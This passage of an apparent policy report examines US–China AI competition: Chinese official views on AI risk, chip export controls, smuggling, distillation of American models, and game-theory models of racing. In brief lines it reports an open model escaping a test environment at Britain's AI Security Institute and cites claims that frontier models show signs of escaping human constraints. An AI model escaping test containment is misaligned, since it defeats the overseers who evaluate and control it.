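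*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage under a new headline. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

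The warning about survival is only one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. Qing Yuan does not suggest slowing down, and recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy. Still, the party's main theory journal would probably not print the warning if the leadership thought the idea was foolish. *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), published in the People's Daily in January, had already discussed the subject with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

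Other dangers seem more urgent to many officials. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical computer systems. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of AI acting on its own.

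The foreign ministry also dismissed Dario Amodei's September call to slow AI development as "fearmongering". According to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), the official replies were overwhelmingly about other parts of his essay, which attacked the Communist Party and asked for tighter chip controls. Sheehan and Zhuang disagree with the Americans who concluded from the reaction that China would reject any cooperation on safety. In the wider Chinese technology world, they found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but some influential policy advisers told them privately that they were interested in the idea.

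So far, China regulates what AI does in public more strictly than how capable it becomes. It has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition, but its safety frameworks are only guidance. Under guidelines that regulators issued in May 2026, developers of AI agents should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Developers may hire outsiders to assess safety, but unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside the companies.

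A broader law may follow. On 3 November the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. A law requiring companies to test models before publishing their weights would be a real constraint, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In August Kimi K3, a model that anyone can run, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

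### Signs of a state race to superintelligence

A government that expected the first country to build superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage would probably hide its best research, gather its scarce chips in one or two places and tell the laboratories what to build.

Secrecy is the easiest of these to look for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. By contrast, Thompson notes that Chinese AI researchers are publishing more papers on AI that could govern its own improvement, a subject that a secret project would want to protect. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A hidden military laboratory is possible, but a frontier model needs a huge data centre and some of the country's best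 engineers, and people would notice if either disappeared from the commercial market.

China does not appear to have gathered its computing power into a national project either. Dozens of companies compete for it. ByteDance, by far the biggest spender, is a private company that makes most of its money from apps and advertising. China has run centralised projects before, most famously the one that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Xi has praised that tradition in general terms but has not organised AI the same way.

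The evidence on state direction is more mixed. The state has mostly used its influence over developers to control content, promote Chinese chips and get AI into more products. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls this "managed pluralism". Beijing could still give the laboratories new orders within weeks, so its hands-off attitude toward AGI is less reassuring than the lack of secrecy.

By two of these signs, the United States looks more like a country racing to superintelligence than China does. Its frontier companies keep their best models closed, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But private companies made those choices, and they could have made them purely for profit.

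### Whether the restraint would last

Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could draw China into one. Chinese officials have long repeated a maxim that would support joining: "those who fall behind get beaten". Mao adapted it from Stalin, and Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes it as a cornerstone of how the country's leaders explain policy. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that it would all be over if America lost AI to China, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American computer networks and nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who believed him would have as much reason to fear an American superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear experts find the claim hard to accept, but it could still frighten a government into racing.

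If Beijing does start a crash programme, the trigger could well be an American model that can break into Chinese banks and power stations, and softer language from Washington would do little to prevent such a reaction. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that it shocked China as DeepSeek's R1 had shocked the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that the American government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

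China's restraint may also be due to a lack of enough good chips to do anything else. Qian suspects that each side's idea of AGI reflects what it already has, which is factories and robots in China and computing power in America. If so, Chinese leaders might become interested in superintelligence as soon as they had enough chips to pursue it.

The chip shortage probably explains much of the companies' behaviour, since several of them say they want AGI. It explains the government's behaviour less well. A government desperate to reach superintelligence with too few chips would have more reason to pool them, but Beijing has left them spread among companies that use many of them to run shopping, video and chat apps. Beijing may, however, believe that competition produces better models than a state project would. The best test will come when Chinese factories can make many more advanced chips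 and the government has to decide whether to let all of those companies buy them or reserve a large share for one laboratory.

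## Chip export controls, smuggling and the copying of models

China is short of advanced chips partly because of American policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, although it has loosened the rules several times. China has responded by limiting exports of rare earths and pushing its companies to use Chinese chips. Those companies have worked around the shortage by renting computing power abroad, training on the outputs of American models and, in some cases, using smuggled chips.

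### How an AI chip is made

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia designs. It prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Washington can restrict exports by all these companies because they rely on American tools, software or designs. ASML has never sold China an extreme ultraviolet machine, so China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to make advanced chips on older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips.

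### American controls up to 2025

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as the legal summary *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Officials use total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

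The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling China chips that were otherwise nearly as good. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed requirement. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is poor at training models because its TPP is only about 2,400, but good at running them because its memory is fast.

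In December 2024 the Biden administration also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, since a Chinese processor without it would spend much of its time waiting for data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

Chips could still reach China through other countries. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that would have let countries buy more chips if they accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also covered some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

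The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. The Cairo Review explains that officials saw running models as the last part of AI they could still block, because reasoning models and agents need so much computing power after training. The administration reversed the decision in July and later asked Nvidia for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. JPMorganChase attributes Washington's softer line partly to US dependence on Chinese minerals and partly to lobbying by AI companies, which argued that restrictions cost them revenue they needed to stay ahead.

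### The conditional sale of H200 chips

In January 2026 Washington went further and agreed to consider exports of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set these conditions, among others:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
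- China and Macau may receive at most half as many units as customers in the United States.
- The sale must not delay any American customer's order.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Most of these conditions protect American supply, which was probably easy to promise because the leading American companies were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The US government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

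The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was less keen. In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. Each company could have up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

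Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same article repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Hong Kong would be a convenient place to store them because American rules treat it as part of China, while Beijing's import limits apply to the mainland. But at roughly $27,000 each, sales of $2.4 billion amount to only about 90,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 chips as sales, or the reported figure is much too high.

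### The rules at the end of 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in places like Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) in total. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

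The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally ends most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. Exports of the H200 to China still need case-by-case approval, and officials still refuse exports of anything more powerful by default.

McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American rules still do not stop companies from selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Congress to strengthen the controls before the end of the year. One bill, the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best that Chinese chipmakers can still buy.

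### China's countermeasures

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory equipment. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production. That autumn Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and Beijing announced much broader mineral controls. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, Beijing suspended its new controls for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. Beijing could therefore use minerals to do immediate economic harm in response to American controls, which take years to have their full effect.

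Beijing has also tried to make Nvidia's chips unnecessary. Regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed it again, and in late 2025 Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. Limits on H200 imports serve the same purpose. They hurt Chinese AI developers in the short run but give Huawei and other chipmakers customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips.

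The best-known Chinese AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, is much better than the H20 at raw processing and somewhat worse than the H200:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. According to a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Huawei's output had about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and the share was likely to fall to 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

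There is no reliable count of all the AI chips in China. A 2025 survey by Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. The survey missed most of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide theirs. It also counted computers by location, so China's share left out those that Chinese companies rented abroad. A ratio of five to one is still plausible, because the big American companies also spend five to six times as much as the Chinese ones.

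### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

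Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more guarded. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This does not show how thoroughly Nvidia checked for diversion. The company has since appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect smuggling, but Huang said no company could stop it alone.

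Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. A former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, had a personal relationship with Huang. Huang denied giving the executive confidential information or believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

McGuire lists several warning signs about Megaspeed. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world and four days after a new Singaporean company took ownership of it. At the time it had no customers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's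 chips kept supplying it. Investigators have not established how many of its chips went to China or what Nvidia knew. Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer, so Chinese engineers could have used many of the chips without the chips leaving Southeast Asia.

Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and Huang gave no number. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. But if the middle estimate is about right, smuggling brought China almost as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were probably better than Huawei's.

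### Copying by distillation

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese developer from learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends hard questions to a strong model, keeps the useful answers and trains another model to give similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, so they needed the more expensive o1 only once for each answer. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 10,750 examples in two languages.

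Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. It can't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs a lot of computing power. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

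On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI, three American security agencies, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies used middlemen to get around geographic limits and extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

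China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, said American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found that American developers do build products on Chinese models. But the comparison is weak, because Chinese companies publish those models for others to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the use that the agencies describe.

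### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. After American officials in July accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property, several researchers said there was no evidence of theft, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

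The agencies' September document is more detailed, but it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have confused the original models with later versions of V3. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the document for exactly what each company copied.

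DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Most of the model's general knowledge must have come from elsewhere. But developers use much less data in the last stages of training, when they teach skills such as reasoning and programming, and a few billion excellent examples could save them months. Distillation probably explains much of the speed with which Chinese developers match each new American skill, but much less of their ability to build strong models at all.

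tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from America through smuggling, distillation and spying. The distinction matters for any decision to slow down, because if American companies paused, Chinese developers would have less to take from them and China would catch up more slowly than it does now. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves special attention because it may be important and relatively easy to reduce.

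### Whether controls buy time

Supporters of chip controls want to preserve a lead that American companies could use in part to work on safety. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

A rough calculation can convert a gap in computing power into a lag in time. Suppose that more chips and better algorithms together make the effective computing power behind the best models grow tenfold a year. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would then be log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years behind, or a little over eight months. Doubling its computing power would shorten the lag by about three and a half months. Epoch AI measured a similar average lag of seven months, though the match could be a coincidence.

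The export controls account for only part of China's lag behind the United States. American companies spend far more, so they would probably have more chips even if China could buy freely. There is also no clear sign that the lag has grown since the controls began. Recent estimates range from two to nine months, and in July some analysts thought Kimi K3 could reduce it to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The lag might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that directly.

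Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the controls do more harm than good. They have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, in Triolo's estimate, and made it harder to involve China in international work on AI safety. Triolo also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were about to reach AGI with chips from TSMC, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered.

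The concern about distrust is hard to dismiss, since the American government has said that it wants to delay China's AI. The claim that controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency is only partly right. China had a state chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls, and it limited H200 imports even when Washington was willing to allow them. But the controls led private Chinese companies, which would have preferred Nvidia, to help Huawei improve its chips and software.

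Self-sufficiency would also weaken Washington's bargaining position. It could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI, but China has less reason to accept as its own chips improve. H200s already look like a poor bargaining tool. Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory are probably better ones, because China still struggles to replace them. Washington would waste that advantage if it sold them now without asking for anything on safety, or if it waited until China could make its own.

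### What the loosening says about Washington

The decision to let China buy the H200 in return for a 25 per cent tariff makes more sense if American officials expect a long commercial contest. They would be unlikely to allow the sales if they expected superintelligence within a few years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and much of the administration's AI policy rests on the same idea.

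Fear of losing access to minerals is another explanation, and it is compatible with taking the race very seriously. It fits the H20 reversal and the 2025 truce well, but is less convincing for the H200, a far more powerful chip that Beijing then didn't want in large numbers. AsiaOne notes that Huang had lobbied for H200 sales for months.

The administration also seems divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule on remote access, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely volunteer that others wrote their rules, so the bureau may not have wanted this one.

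Loosening the export controls weakens the argument that the US shouldn't give up any of its few months' lead for safety testing, because selling chips to China also reduces that lead. AI companies can fairly answer that they don't set export policy, and Anthropic has opposed the sales. Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to allow them. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects to pass this year, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

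## When racing pays for a country: the game-theory models

Whether the United States or China gains by racing depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of such choices, to build at least half a dozen models of the AI race. In most of them, a country gains by racing when coming first is worth much more than coming second, but both countries can hold back if they fear a catastrophe enough. The level of fear required varies widely between models and depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

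### The security dilemma

A country that arms itself to feel safer can frighten its rival into arming as well, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even between two governments that only want to defend themselves. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is worse when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

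Defensive and offensive uses of AI are often hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a power company fix them or help an army exploit them. If the Pentagon ordered a huge data centre to protect American networks, Chinese planners could not tell from its size what it was for, and would probably assume the worst. Chip controls have a similar effect, since Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, whatever their supporters intend.

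A race can therefore start even if neither country wants one. Whether they could stop depends on what each would do if it were certain the other had stopped.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. A country's best outcome is 4 and its worst is 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

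| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

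The trust game, also called the stag hunt, swaps the two best outcomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this model, each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither country could do better by changing only its own choice.

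In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties because each country wants to cheat even if it is sure that the other is complying. In the trust game, a treaty needs only enough evidence to convince each country that the other is complying.

Some heads of AI companies say their preferences match those in the trust game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. No such offer exists, so these answers committed neither man to anything and are weak evidence of what either company would do.

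### The first model of an AI race

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

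A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, the range over which skill can vary. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds risk in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

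s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety. The race is safer when the technology depends more on skill (a larger μ), because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

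| | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, while more teams usually increase it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points to a newer model with a similar result, in which splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them toward speed. In the 2013 model, however, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and extra teams make a weak team less likely to win.

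Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know how skilled they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes less care over safety to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the best team lowers its safety just far enough that the second-best has no reason to overtake it, so the danger is greater when the two are close in skill. Public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge when teams are hostile, but it can be safer when they are friendlier, as in the last row.

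The teams in this model choose once and never react to one another, so they can't reach an agreement or notice that a rival has slowed down. The model therefore doesn't establish that Washington and Beijing should keep their progress secret from each other. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. At full enmity, the model also assigns a value of 0 to both a disaster and losing to a rival, so it can't represent a government that fears extinction more than defeat.

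### Two prizes and a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues model the race with four numbers. Two countries each choose between careful development and accelerated development, which is faster but does less to limit risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a prize A, and the other gets a smaller prize B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, whoever wins.

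When both are careful, each can expect (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first part is what a country gains from the better odds that acceleration brings, and c is the loss from the danger. If the gain is larger than c, a country wants to accelerate even when its rival is careful, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, a country wants to be careful as long as its rival is. The paper calls this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust game.

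Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the careful country wins three times in ten. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.2, and first place is worth 6 more than second, so the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The game changes when the shared cost exceeds 1.2.

| What happens | Expected result | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates and its rival is careful | 8.2 − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
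| Both are careful | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both accelerate | 7 − c | 6 | 5 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 5.8 − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The best outcome for a country is accelerating alone if the cost is 1 and both countries being careful if it is 2. But like the companies that race toward a loss, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains 1.2 by accelerating too, whatever the cost.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If careful development earns more during that time than accelerated development, restraint can be stable even when the prize is tempting. In the example with a cost of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI each year, careful development would have to earn only about 0.02 more a year. But companies with the newest model usually win customers, so acceleration may well earn more.

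The countries can then still hold back if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. This works if both value the future enough, if each can see what the other is doing, and if neither knows which round will be the last. If they do know, they have no reason to hold back in the final round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time is left to punish the other side, so restraint would be hardest to keep in the last year or two, when it would matter most.

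In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root's game also lets the two countries sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the expected result, and repetition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes existential dangers that build up over time.

### What a larger prize does

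If both prizes are 1,000 times larger and the cost of the danger stays the same, first place is worth 10,000, second place is worth 4,000, and the gain from accelerating is 1,200. A government that would have held back at a cost of 2 now accelerates, and would do so even at a cost of 1,199. Officials who come to see AI as a $30 trillion industry may therefore accept dangers they would have refused when they saw it as a better search engine.

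As in the contest model for companies, the gap between the prizes matters more than their size. If first place were worth 1,010 and second place 1,004, a country would still gain only 1.2 by accelerating.

Treating the harm from a disaster as fixed is reasonable for a cyberattack or a damaged power grid, but much less so for extinction, which would destroy the prize as well. Suppose instead that a country starts with 100, and that acceleration by either side brings some chance of losing everything, including the winnings. With prizes of 10 and 4, a country would accelerate against a careful rival only if that chance were below about 1 per cent. With prizes 1,000 times larger, it would accept a chance of up to 14.5 per cent. The limit never reaches 15 per cent, however large the prizes become, because a country with a bigger prize also has more to lose.

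A larger prize can therefore justify a lot of extra risk, but not unlimited risk, to a government that understands it could lose the prize too. One limitation Abraham and colleagues list is that their model assumes the cost does not depend on the prize.

### How bad a catastrophe must be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two countries would pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. They measure everything against a safe win, which is worth 1:

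- C is how bad a loss of control would be. It can be much larger than 1.
- W is the winner's advantage. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W.
- s is the chance that a racing country's AI is safe. A pausing country's AI is always safe.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is how much uncertainty there is about who wins.

They set s at 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is a judgement based loosely on surveys. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

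A country that races against a pausing rival gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A country will pause alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))r/(1 − s) − 1

It will pause even while its rival races if:

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)r/(1 − s) − 1

In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. For two equal countries, r is 0.5. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The first formula then gives about 1.6 and the second about 8.9.

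If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the only stable outcome is a race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 both a race and a mutual pause are stable, as in the trust game. Above 8.9 both countries pause whatever the other does, an outcome with the name Safe Harmony. Other values move these limits a long way:

| Two equal countries | Mutual pausing becomes stable | Mutual racing stops being stable |
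|---|---|---|
| W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty about who wins (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk (s = 0.95) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, no cost is high enough to end a race that both countries expect, because one hurried country creates the whole danger and a rival's care does nothing to reduce it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe, so a country that pauses may still win and prevent it. If the model of Abraham and colleagues is changed to include this assumption, it also has a cost above which the race is no longer stable. With prizes of 10 and 4, mutual care becomes stable at a cost of 1.7, and mutual acceleration stops being stable at 4.

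The word "pause" is misleading, however. When both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but does so safely. This is closer to two very careful programmes than to the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. It also makes restraint look more attractive, because each country keeps an even chance of winning the whole prize.

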